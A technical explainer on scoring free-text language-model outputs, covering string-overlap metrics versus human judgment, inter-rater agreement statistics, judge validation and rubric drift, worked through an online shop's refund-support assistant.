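# Graded Evaluation of Free-Text Model Outputs and Score Tracking Across Releases

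## What replaces a pass/fail assertion when the output is free text?

Graded evaluation means scoring a language model's answers by degree, on qualities such as relevance, tone and factual accuracy. The conventional alternative is the assertion, a test that passes or fails depending on whether an output meets a fixed condition. An assertion is enough for a function that computes sales tax, because a developer only needs to check that the output equals the right amount. Written answers are harder to test this way because a model can answer the same question correctly in many different wordings. Teams that build products on language models ask the system the same questions each time they change it, and track the average score and its spread from one version to the next.

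Take an online shop with a support assistant that runs on a language model. The shop refunds the full price of anything a customer returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes that a pair of shoes arrived two weeks ago and asks whether it is too late to send them back. Here are four answers the assistant might give:

- "No, you still have time. You can return the shoes within 30 days of delivery for a full refund."
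- "You're fine. The return window is 30 days from delivery, so you have about two weeks left, and we refund the full price."
- "Not too late at all! Send them back before the 30 days are up and you'll get all your money back."
- "No, you still have time. You can return the shoes within 90 days of delivery for a full refund."

Suppose a developer stored the first answer as the expected value and wrote an equality assertion against it. The first answer would pass. The next two would fail, though they would serve the customer just as well. The 90-day answer would rightly fail, but the test log wouldn't distinguish that failure from the two false alarms. Looser assertions can also give wrong results. An assertion that the answer contains the word "refund" would pass the 90-day answer and fail the cheerful one about getting all your money back. An assertion that it contains "30 days" would sort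 these four correctly, but it would fail a correct answer that said "a month" and pass an incorrect one that promised a refund "even after 30 days".

A fluent wrong answer of this sort has cost a company money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's web page ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular.

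### Why the equality test breaks

The equality test assumes one right output per input. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in these systems as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that one query has a range of acceptable responses. That range can depend on the reader, since a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers. An exact check can also wrongly reject a numeric answer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because a grader expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" wrong. The score was 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults in the tasks and gave the model less restrictive surrounding software.

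The output also changes when nothing else does. A model normally picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero does not remove all the variation, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union. One remaining source is the way a provider batches requests on its machines. So a test can pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon with no change to the system, which Huo and colleagues compare to the "flaky" tests of ordinary software. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

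Quality also comes in degrees. An answer can be correct but curt, or correct and warm but missing a condition the customer needs to know. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, then fails to process the refund. That agent does much better than one that fails at the first step, but a single pass/fail result for the whole task records both as failures. Practitioners disagree about whether a numeric scale or a set of separate yes/no checks records the difference better.

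### The working vocabulary

Graded evaluation has a small stock of terms, which the refund question can illustrate.

| Term | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One test case: a prompt, any context it needs, and sometimes a reference answer | The question about the shoes, with the refund policy attached |
| Eval suite | A fixed collection of items with the rules for scoring answers to them | The shop's support questions and their scoring rules |
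| Release | Any version put into use, whether the change lies in the model, the system prompt, the settings or the surrounding software | The assistant after someone rewrites its standing instructions |
| Run | One pass of a release through the eval suite, producing at least one answer per item | Putting every question to the new version |
| Dimension | One quality scored separately | Factuality |
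| Rubric | The written instructions that say what each score or criterion means | "1 = agrees with the policy throughout; 0 = contradicts it" |
| Reference answer | An answer written or approved in advance, against which evaluators compare outputs | The stored 30-day answer |
| Judge | A language model prompted to score another model's answers | A second model that reads the policy, the rubric and the reply |

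A criterion is narrower than a dimension: it is a single yes/no statement in a rubric, such as "the answer gives the 30-day limit".

Terms vary between sources. Anthropic calls an item a task and each attempt at it a trial, while NAAIMES calls an item a "test item" and uses "testing run" only for a whole set of evaluations. Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing*, part of Google's documentation for web programmers, uses "criteria" for what the table calls dimensions. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, offers an analogy that works with any of these terms. The items are an exam paper, perhaps with an answer key, the metric is the grading scale, and the evaluator is the teacher who marks it. The evaluator may be a person, a judge or rule-based code.

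### Mean, variance and standard error

Scores for individual answers are of little use to a team until it summarises them. For example, if five answers receive factuality scores of 0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.9, the mean score is 0.8.

Variance measures how widely the scores scatter around that mean. The five scores differ from 0.8 by 0.1, 0, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1. Squaring the differences keeps the negative one from cancelling the others, and the squares add up to 0.22. Dividing by four, one less than the number of scores, gives a variance of 0.055. The smaller divisor corrects for the fact that scores are always a little closer to their own mean than to the true one. Most of the total, 0.16 out of 0.22, comes from the single answer that scored 0.4. A team can use the variance to distinguish this case from one where all five answers scored 0.8, which would have the same mean but a variance of zero.

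The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 0.23 here. It measures the spread in the same units as the scores.

Standard error answers a different question: how far is the measured mean likely to lie from the mean that unlimited data would give? For n independent scores with standard deviation s, the formula is

standard error = s / √n

which here is 0.23 divided by the square root of 5, or about 0.10. A mean of 0.80 from these five scores is therefore quite compatible with a long-run mean of 0.70 or 0.90. Because n enters through its square root, a team has to collect four times as many scores to halve the standard error. The formula also treats the five answers as a sample of the questions customers might ask. Five answers to one question would tell the team about that question only.

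### The process from start to finish

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute about its draft guidance, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Still, the published guides follow much the same order of work, which is easiest to see in an example. Suppose the shop's team has shortened the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every customer message, and wants to know whether the answers have got worse.

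The team first needs test items. Many teams start with "vibe checks", unstructured tests that come before any formal metric. Twelve participants described them in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models. Anthropic recommends turning such manual checks and user-reported failures into the first items, and considers 20 to 50 enough to start. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. The set should cover cases where a behaviour ought to occur and cases where it ought not to, so the shop would include a customer who writes on day 31.

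Next the new release answers every item, and the team stores the answers. As NAAIMES advises, the team also stores the model version, provider, prompt templates and settings that produced them, because a later reader cannot interpret the scores without these. Either a judge, a person or code then scores each answer on each dimension, following the rubric. If a judge does the scoring, NAAIMES recommends that people check a representative sample of its scores.

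The team averages the scores for each dimension but also keeps the individual results, because a mean can stay level while one group of questions gets worse and another gets better. It also generates and scores several answers per item. IMDA notes that repeating the test on just a well-chosen subset can reveal unstable results, and that large swings between runs make it hard to draw a confident conclusion.

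Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Assurance*, a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, that a score has meaning only relative to the baseline it is replacing. For a fair comparison with the previous release, the rubric, judge and items have to stay the same. Chrome for Developers' *Run evaluations* recommends about 1,000 static inputs before a major deployment, so that a drop in the score reflects a change in the system and not in the questions. But a team that adjusts its prompt every day to score better on the same questions may end up fitting those questions alone. The guide therefore adds a final test on 1,000 inputs drawn afresh from an unseen pool for each release candidate.

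Finally, the team plots each dimension's mean and spread across releases and sets a threshold. When a score crosses it, someone must read the answers to find out whether the assistant made a real mistake or the scoring rejected a valid reply. IMDA rejects any universal threshold because a medical diagnosis tool needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry desk. Anthropic does not take its own scores at face value until someone has read the answers.

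### What stays an assertion

Many requirements on a free-text system are either met or not, and the same guides use ordinary code to check these. The example application in Chrome for Developers' documentation generates a motto and a colour palette for a company. Plain code checks that the output is valid JSON (a machine-readable text format), that the colours are in the right notation, that no field is empty and that the motto has six words or fewer. A judge assesses whether the motto suits the brand. The rule-based checks run on 10 to 30 fixed inputs every time a programmer merges new code, and the target is a 100% pass rate.

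The shop's assistant would have a similar list. If each reply is sent in a JSON record, the record must parse and contain the required fields, such as an order number. The reply must fit the chat window's length limit and must not contain certain strings, such as a competitor's name or an unfilled placeholder for the customer's name. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a question-and-answer guide that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, applies the same principle to actions. If an assistant is supposed to create a contact, code can query the database and check that exactly one matching record exists. In Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent, code likewise confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and that a refund of no more than $100 went through, while a judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

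Badagi and colleagues reserve the word "test" for these deterministic checks and "evaluation" for scores over many cases. They advise running the deterministic checks first because they cost almost nothing. They warn that a single pass/fail verdict on variable behaviour hides how often it fails, and that using a judge to inspect a data format wastes money when a line of code could do it. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) observes that rule-based checks are clear and repeatable but establish only the requirements they cover. For example, a reply that wrongly promises a 90-day refund can still pass checks for valid JSON, length and forbidden strings.

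### The running example: 200 support prompts

Suppose the shop's eval suite contains 200 support prompts about refunds, deliveries, billing and account access, which is at the top of IMDA's range for a wide topic. Each prompt comes with the policy text that applies to it, and some also come with a reference answer. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of three dimensions. Relevance is whether the answer addresses what the customer asked. Tone is whether it is courteous and suits the situation, since a grieving customer needs a different tone from someone with a late parcel. Factuality is whether its statements agree with the shop's policies and records.

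Under this scheme, the 90-day answer might score 1.0 for relevance, 0.8 for tone and 0 for factuality. Averaging these to 0.6 would make the reply look mediocre and hide the fact that it misled the customer, so the shop keeps a separate mean for each dimension. With one answer per item, a run yields 600 scores, 200 for each dimension. If the factuality scores had the same variance as the five in the earlier calculation, 0.055, the standard error of their mean would be about 0.017, compared with 0.10 for the five.

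## Why do string-matching checks disagree with human reviewers?

Code can score the shop's 200 answers almost instantly by comparing the wording of each one with its reference answer, and the same answer always gets the same score. But this score measures shared wording, while human reviewers look for shared meaning. They may therefore accept a correct answer that scored badly because it used different words, or reject a wrong answer that scored well because its wording was close to the reference.

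### How the scores work

Exact match is an equality assertion used as a metric. It scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference, usually after ignoring details such as capitalization, and 0 otherwise.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. F1 combines them:

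F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This works out as twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both texts.

The reference is the stored 30-day answer from the shoe question, which has 19 words. The cheerful reply about getting all your money back has 21 words and shares only "the", "30" and "days" with the reference, so its F1 is 6/40, or 0.15. The reply that wrongly gives 90 days has 19 words and shares 18 of them, so its F1 is 36/38, or 0.95. Any pass mark low enough to accept the correct reply would also accept the wrong one.

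BLEU and ROUGE extend the count to n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. BLEU was introduced in 2002 to measure machine translation. It calculates precision for runs of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean, and lowers the score if the answer is shorter than the reference. For the 90-day reply, the four precisions are 18/19, 16/18, 14/17 and 12/16, which gives a BLEU score of 0.85. The cheerful reply shares no three-word run with the reference, so it scores 0. ROUGE, introduced in 2004, is a family of measures for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words found in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

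| Score | Correct reply ("all your money back") | Wrong reply ("90 days") |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| ROUGE-L (F1 form) | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.85 |
| Factuality, by a human reviewer | 1 | 0 |

All these formulas give every word the same weight, so a number that determines whether a customer gets a refund counts no more than the word "the".

### How far the scores agree with human labels

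In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on four reading datasets, where a model reads a passage and the reference is something short, such as a name or a number. Eight models answered the questions. Two of the researchers then marked 1,288 answers as correct or incorrect, eight for each of 161 questions with valid references.

They measured agreement as a correlation, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relation. Exact match had an average correlation of 0.22 with the human labels, F1 had 0.40, and the three judges ranged from 0.65 to 0.85. They used a pass mark of 0.5 for F1, and no other pass mark they tried raised its correlation above about 0.45.

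Many of the rejected answers were plainly right. "93.5%" failed against a reference of "93.5", and a full sentence reporting two field goals failed against "2". Both failed because of their format, as did "96.12", which the benchmark grader rejected for having too few decimal places.

Only one person labelled each sample, so the study can't show how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. The labelled sample also seems to contain unusually many answers that exact match rejects. None of the Llama 3.1 70B answers in it matched their references exactly, yet in the full experiment the same model matched on 61% of the questions in one dataset and 34% in another. The score of 0.22 may therefore understate how well exact match does on an ordinary batch.

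Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, give a more favourable picture of exact match, at least for the answers it accepts. They used a looser version that accepts an answer if the reference appears anywhere inside it, and compared the results with the majority verdict of three graduate students. On four sets of factual questions, the check wrongly accepted at most 0.7% of answers but wrongly rejected 17.0% to 34.7%. For example, it rejected "School of Medicine at Harvard" because the reference was "Harvard Medical School". Its false acceptances included an answer that gave 1944 as the start of a war, when the reference gave 1944 as the end.

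So a match was good evidence that an answer was right, but a miss was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. This probably depends on the kind of question. A wrong answer to a trivia question seldom contains the correct person's full name, but a wrong answer about refunds could easily contain "30 days".

Comparing meanings numerically doesn't solve the problem either. BERTScore compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words in context. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Badshah and Sajjad found that BERTScore wrongly accepted 17.7% to 29.7% of answers. It gives a high score to the claim that a treaty "ended in 1919" when the reference says it "was signed in 1919", because the sentences are otherwise similar.

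More recent models produce the same disagreements. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked models for lists of facts and scored the answers with both ROUGE and a judge. In a check on 571 answers, the judge-based scores correlated at 0.965 with scores from human grading. On simple lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.8% by ROUGE and 67.7% by the judge. When it also had to give details about each entry, it scored 68.3% by ROUGE but only 50.3% by the judge. A likely reason is that an entry with one wrong year still shares most of its words with the reference. ROUGE can also score a correct answer too low, because it doesn't treat "title game" and "championship game" as equivalent.

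Word overlap can be useful for identifying which fact an answer is about, even when it is a poor measure of whether the answer is correct. In the same study, ROUGE was used to pair each entry in the model's list with the closest entry in the reference before the judge graded anything, and 99.7% of the pairs were correct.

### Why a metric can rank systems well and misjudge single answers

The best evidence for overlap metrics comes from Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), whose *CUS-QA* is a set of questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. When comparing whole systems on text questions, they report correlations above 0.85 between human judgments and BLEU, ROUGE-L and chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. Their table of rank correlations is a little less favourable, with 0.87 for chrF, 0.83 for ROUGE-L and 0.73 for BLEU. The human evaluation also covered only five models,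 so swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking would lower the correlation to 0.9.

They attribute the high figures to the large share of names in the answers. Most of the references are short noun phrases, and there are few other ways to write the name of the Czech singer Karel Kryl. But when they compared scores for individual answers, the correlation fell to 0.59 for chrF and 0.48 for ROUGE-L, compared with 0.79 for a judge.

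Both results can hold because errors on single answers can cancel out in an average. Suppose a check accepts 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A system that is right 80% of the time will score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.50. One that is right 60% of the time will score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.40. The check puts the systems in the right order even though it rejects four in ten of their correct answers. In general, if it accepts a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones, a system with true accuracy *p* has an expected score of

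b + (a − b) × p

which rises with *p* as long as *a* is larger than *b*.

However, *a* and *b* have to be about the same for every system, and they depend on how each system writes. On DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers, Ho and colleagues found that the small Qwen 2 model scored 18.1% under exact match and the large one scored 13.9%. When a judge re-marked the answers that had failed exact match, the scores rose to 48.5% and 78.3%. The large model was apparently much better at the questions but less likely to reply with only the reference string.

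ROUGE produced a similar reversal in Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's results. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 under the judge (40.1% to 35.0%) but lower under ROUGE (38.8% to 40.0%). Flash Lite followed the requested flat format on only 3.8% of simple lists, which probably reduced its word overlap on answers that the judge accepted.

This is a serious problem when comparing releases, because a new system prompt often changes the style of the answers. Suppose the shop's assistant used to give the reference answer word for word, and now adds 19 words of pleasantries that don't occur in the reference. Its F1 would fall from 1 to 0.67, and the chart would show a steep decline in quality even though the customer still got the right information.

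Longer answers leave more room for this kind of variation. Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, had people mark models' worked solutions to 50 statistics problems for correctness, explanation and reasoning. BLEU's rank correlation with the human marks was about 0.1 on each, and BERTScore's was below 0.05. This study used a different correlation measure from the others, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but both show almost no relation. BLEU and ROUGE still appear in research papers as easily computed baselines, but they have little practical use for evaluating a support assistant that writes whole paragraphs.

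### When the reference answer is wrong

Any check that relies on a reference answer also inherits its mistakes. Ho and colleagues sampled 200 questions from established research datasets and removed those with an incorrect reference, nearly one in five, which left 161. A model that answered the removed questions correctly would have lost marks under exact match, F1, or any judge that followed the reference faithfully.

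Careful checking can greatly reduce the problem. At least three people assessed every question in ListQA, and a later audit found errors in 8 of 481, or 1.7%. Most of these errors came from ambiguous wording in the question.

Even a small error rate in the reference answers matters more as models improve. If 2% of references are wrong, they will account for roughly 7% of the failures of a system that is wrong 20% of the time, but about half the failures of a system that is wrong only 2% of the time.

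Reference answers also go out of date. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite a finding that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions in popular factual datasets already have outdated answers. If the shop extends its return window to 45 days without updating the eval suite, the check will mark every correct answer about the new limit as wrong.

### When a string check is enough

A string check is enough when someone can list every acceptable form of the answer in advance and no plausible wrong answer would contain one of them. An order number meets both conditions, but the phrase "30 days" in the shoe question meets neither.

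Sometimes the team can change the output so that the rule applies. For example, the assistant could put the return window in a separate numeric field, and code could compare it with 30 as a number, treating "30" and "30.0" as equal. This would verify only the field, so a person or a judge would still need to check the sentence that the customer reads.

If the references are distinctive but the wording varies, a string check can still save work by accepting the matches and sending everything else to a judge. Ho and colleagues got nearly the same scores this way as when the judge marked every answer. Before relying on the method, the shop should label a sample of answers by hand and count wrong acceptances separately from wrong rejections, because wrong acceptances never reach the judge.

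## What is the right score when human reviewers disagree with one another?

Hand labels are useful for checking an automatic score only if the people who write them agree. One of the shop's support managers might score the tone of the cheerful reply about getting all your money back at 0.9, and another might score it at 0.5. What the team should do depends on why the managers differ.

### Why reviewers disagree

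Some disagreements come from slips, such as reading "90 days" as "30 days". *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that people labelled inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Random slips tend to cancel out in a mean of numeric scores, but they can bias a pass rate. If 95% of answers deserve to pass and reviewers mislabel 5% at random, the measured pass rate will be 90.5%, because there are far more good answers to mislabel than bad ones.

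Reviewers also differ in strictness. Two reviewers may rank the replies in the same order while one scores everything 0.2 lower. If the stricter reviewer scores only the newer release, the mean will drop even if the replies are just as good.

An ambiguous rubric is easier to fix. The shop's rubric calls for a courteous tone that suits the situation, but it doesn't specify whether an exclamation mark is appropriate in a message about a late parcel. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), annotators disagreed on about 8% of one Llama 2 model's answers before they had written guidelines and about 3% afterwards. The annotators also had more practice by then, so the guidelines may not account for the whole drop.

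Other disagreements come from what people value, and these matter most for tone. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets of paired answers. In the first, annotators said which answer they preferred, if either, and their preferences diverged on 39% of pairs. In the second, annotators scored each answer's helpfulness separately from 1 to 5. The researchers inferred preferences from the differences in scores, and these diverged on 24% of pairs. In samples of the disagreements that the researchers examined by hand, answer length played a part in 38% for the first dataset and 44% for the second, while errors played a part in only 14% and 24%. Two reviewers can both follow the rubric carefully and still disagree because one likes brevity and the other likes warmth, and further training would only teach one to imitate the other.

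The shop can separate these causes with little effort. It can find slips by asking a reviewer to score the same answers twice, and differences in strictness by comparing two reviewers' mean scores on the same answers. If each reviewer also names the rubric line behind a disputed score, the team can see whether the reviewers read the rubric differently or want different things.

### Measuring agreement

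Suppose two reviewers mark all 200 answers pass or fail for tone. Each passes 160 of them (80%), and they agree on 170 (85%). But two people who passed 80% of answers at random would often agree too. Both would pass an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers got from chance towards perfect agreement:

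κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. In this case, both reviewers passed 145 answers, both failed 25, and they split on 30, so they agreed on 85% of the answers. Of the 55 answers that at least one reviewer failed, they agreed on 25, or about 45%. A team looking for bad answers would learn more from the 45% than from the 85%.

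Kappa depends heavily on how often reviewers use each label. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9% of labels, only four points more than the shop's reviewers, but their kappa was 0.76. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 54%, which is lower than the shop's because the labels were more evenly split. Kappa can also fall as a system improves, without reviewers becoming careless. If the shop's reviewers each came to pass 90% of answers and still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would rise to 82% and kappa would fall to 0.17.

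Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when scores are close. Even with this credit, Zhang and colleagues report values of only 0.27 and 0.39 for their two datasets.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha compares the average distance between scores for the same answer with the average distance expected by chance, which is calculated by pairing scores from the whole batch. It works with any number of reviewers and with missing scores, and it allows a different measure of distance for each type of scale. Alpha is negative when reviewers disagree more than expected by chance.

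The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numeric scores. It is the share of the variance that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(reviewers) + V(residual))

Suppose one reviewer scores three replies 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for tone, and another scores them 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The variance is 0.04 between replies and 0.02 between reviewers, with no residual variance, so the ICC is 0.67. The consistency version of the ICC leaves out the reviewer variance and gives 1. If different people may mark different releases, the shop needs the version that includes reviewer variance, because reviewers' strictness then affects the comparison. If the same people mark both releases, the consistency version is enough.

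| Coefficient | Suitable data | Use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two reviewers, fixed categories | Two managers marking every answer pass or fail |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of reviewers, with gaps; categories or scales | A rota of five people, three of whom see each answer |
| ICC | Numeric scores | Tone scores from 0 to 1 |

### When more than one score is correct

All three coefficients treat a difference between reviewers' scores as a disagreement, but a single reviewer may consider two different scores defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy, which arises when the instructions or missing context allow several reasonable readings. For example, "You're fine" is friendly on one reading of the shop's tone rubric and offhand on another.

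Most rating tasks use forced choice, where the reviewer must pick one option. The alternative is a response set, where the reviewer selects every option that could reasonably apply. If six reviewers pass a reply and four fail it, the six may think only a pass is defensible and the four only a fail, or all ten may accept both and have broken the tie differently. The forced-choice record is the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from such a record unless the task is fully specified, for instance with a "maybe" option for cases where yes and no are both reasonable.

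They then tested how this affects the choice of judge. They built 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering qualities such as factual consistency, fluency and toxicity, and asked each judge to rate every item both ways, ten times each. The existing human ratings were all forced choices, so the researchers had to model the human response sets. They assumed a probability that someone who had picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it over the range they had measured in the judges.

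In the published version, which covers nine judges, forced-choice validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first for toxicity under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Under response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. A judge and a person can find the same ratings acceptable but pick different ones when they must choose, and forced choice counts that as a disagreement about the answer.

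Because nobody in the study gave a response set, these figures show how badly the selection can go under the model's assumptions, not how often it goes badly. The best forced-choice measure, which compared whole distributions of ratings, did nearly as well as response sets until the assumed probability reached 0.2 to 0.3. In the simulations, rating only 100 items both ways was enough to recover most of the benefit. The shop could start by adding an "either is defensible" option and counting how often reviewers use it.

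### Comparing a judge with a pooled label

Many studies combine several people's ratings into one label, usually the majority or the median, and measure how often a judge agrees with it. They then compare that rate with how often two individual people agree, which gives the judge an unfair advantage.

Suppose three reviewers and a judge are each right about 80% of pass/fail answers and make their errors independently. Two reviewers will agree 68% of the time. The majority of the three will be right about 90% of the time, because two correct reviewers outvote one who is wrong, and the judge will agree with the majority about 74% of the time. Comparing that 74% with the 68% agreement between reviewers makes the judge appear six points better than a reviewer, although they are equally accurate.

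*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) contains an example of this mismatch. People comparing the persuasiveness of two arguments agreed with each other 56% of the time, while the judge agreed with their majority 72% of the time. The study also removed one person at a time and compared both that person and the judge with the remaining people. The judge did at least as well as the removed person in 84.1% of these comparisons, so its advantage may well be real, but the 16-point gap can't establish it.

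He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined the problem on three software tasks. Three people had rated each of 1,163 code summaries, six had rated each of 400 commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change), and nine had rated the readability of each of 124 code snippets. The researchers used the best-performing judge from each original study. For a fair human baseline, they compared each person's ratings with the median of the others' ratings. They also sorted the items by how much the people disagreed.

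Some of their results are below, all measured with Krippendorff's alpha. The "what" score measures how well a message describes a change, and the "why" score measures how well it explains the reason for the change.

| Items | Individual people with one another | Judge with pooled label | Held-out person with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, all 124 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Commit "what", all 400 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
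| Commit "why", all 400 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Commit "why", the 200 most disputed | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

For readability and "why", the held-out person scores higher than the judge on both full sets, although the judge appears to surpass people in the first two columns of figures. On the disputed "why" messages, the judge's lead shrinks from 0.24 to a statistically insignificant 0.06.

Some apparent advantages remained under the fairer baseline. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.41 to 0.45 for content, while held-out people scored close to zero. But the researchers had selected these summaries because the people disagreed, which lowers the human score but not the model's. To measure this effect, they put a person in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other two people disagreed. The person acting as judge then beat the human baseline by 0.48 for Java code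 and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by 0.26 and 0.30 under the same conditions.

Across all items, the original judges scored below the held-out person in all nine comparisons, though some of the gaps were small. The shop can run the same check on a sample of its own answers, but He and colleagues think it needs at least four reviewers per answer to work well. The team should also look at disputed answers separately, because alpha can be much lower on them. For "what", it was 0.57 overall but 0.24 on the 45% of messages that divided people most.

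### Standards that change during the review

Even a single reviewer may change standards while grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers use a tool that suggests evaluation criteria and asks them to grade outputs. The task was to extract names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The developers' criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift.

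Five of the nine developers wanted new criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of failure, and the same five also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them, for example, at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how common this was, they wanted to accept outputs where *most* of the entities were proper nouns. One developer twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite no longer thinking the output was bad.

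The researchers doubt that people would settle on fixed criteria if given more time, because they were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. But the sessions lasted at most 75 minutes, so the study couldn't test this. A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), raises the possibility that such changes are partly overfitting. Reviewers may focus too narrowly on what stands out in the current outputs and forget criteria that still matter.

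Criteria drift can corrupt a trend. If the shop's reviewers get used to exclamation marks between March and June, the mean tone score will rise even if the replies stay the same. The team can protect the trend by numbering each version of the rubric and, after a revision, rescoring the previous release's stored answers under the new wording. This is better than forbidding changes to the rubric, which would also preserve any mistakes in it. The team should also recheck any judge that uses the rubric. According to *When Rubrics Backfire*, rubric edits that left benchmark results intact reduced judges' accuracy in the domain of interest by up to 27.9%.

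### Choosing what to track

The team still has to turn several people's scores into a single target. For example, five reviewers might score a reply's tone 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, with a pass mark of 0.5.

| Target | Result for this reply | Effect on a score tracked over time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 0.6 | Moves gradually, but also moves if a stricter reviewer joins |
| Majority | Pass | Stays flat while opinion shifts, then jumps when the majority changes |
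| Full distribution | Three high scores, two low | Reveals growing division behind a steady mean; needs several reviewers every time |
| Adjudication | Whatever the reviewers agree on after discussion, or a third person decides | Removes many slips, but follows the adjudicator's standard |
| One accountable expert | That person's score | Steady while the person stays and applies the same standard; may jump at a handover |

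The majority score is the riskiest of these for tone. Suppose three of the five reviewers pass every reply in one release and the other two fail every reply. If all five pass every reply in the next release, the average share of passes will rise from 60% to 100%, but the majority score will stay at 100%. If one of the original three fails every reply instead, and the other reviewers don't change their verdicts, the average will fall to 40% and the majority score will fall from 100% to zero.

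Every target depends on who the reviewers are. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared paid crowd workers with screened experts on 2,885 pairs of answers where each group was unanimous. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of the pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, but switching groups changed their win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. If the shop replaced its own staff with agency reviewers between releases, it could mistake a shift of that size for a change in the assistant. It could measure the difference by having staff and agency reviewers score the same stored answers.

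Hiring experts doesn't avoid the choice either, since the two experts on each item in Jha's full dataset disagreed 50.1% of the time. An accountable expert is useful because they have the authority to set the company's tone and can explain the decision. The full distribution of ratings keeps the most information but is hard to automate. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that one common type of reasoning training made models worse at predicting the spread of human ratings where people varied most.

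For factuality, adjudication is the natural target, because the reviewers can settle most disputes by reading the policy. For tone, the shop could track the mean of a fixed panel and plot the spread beside it, or appoint one expert if it has a house style to enforce. In both cases it should store each reviewer's scores under a consistent identifier, because it can calculate a mean or a majority from them later but cannot recover them from a pooled label. Jha had to abandon two other datasets because one had only one rater per conversation and the other had published averages without recording who gave which score.

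## How is a free-text answer given a graded score?

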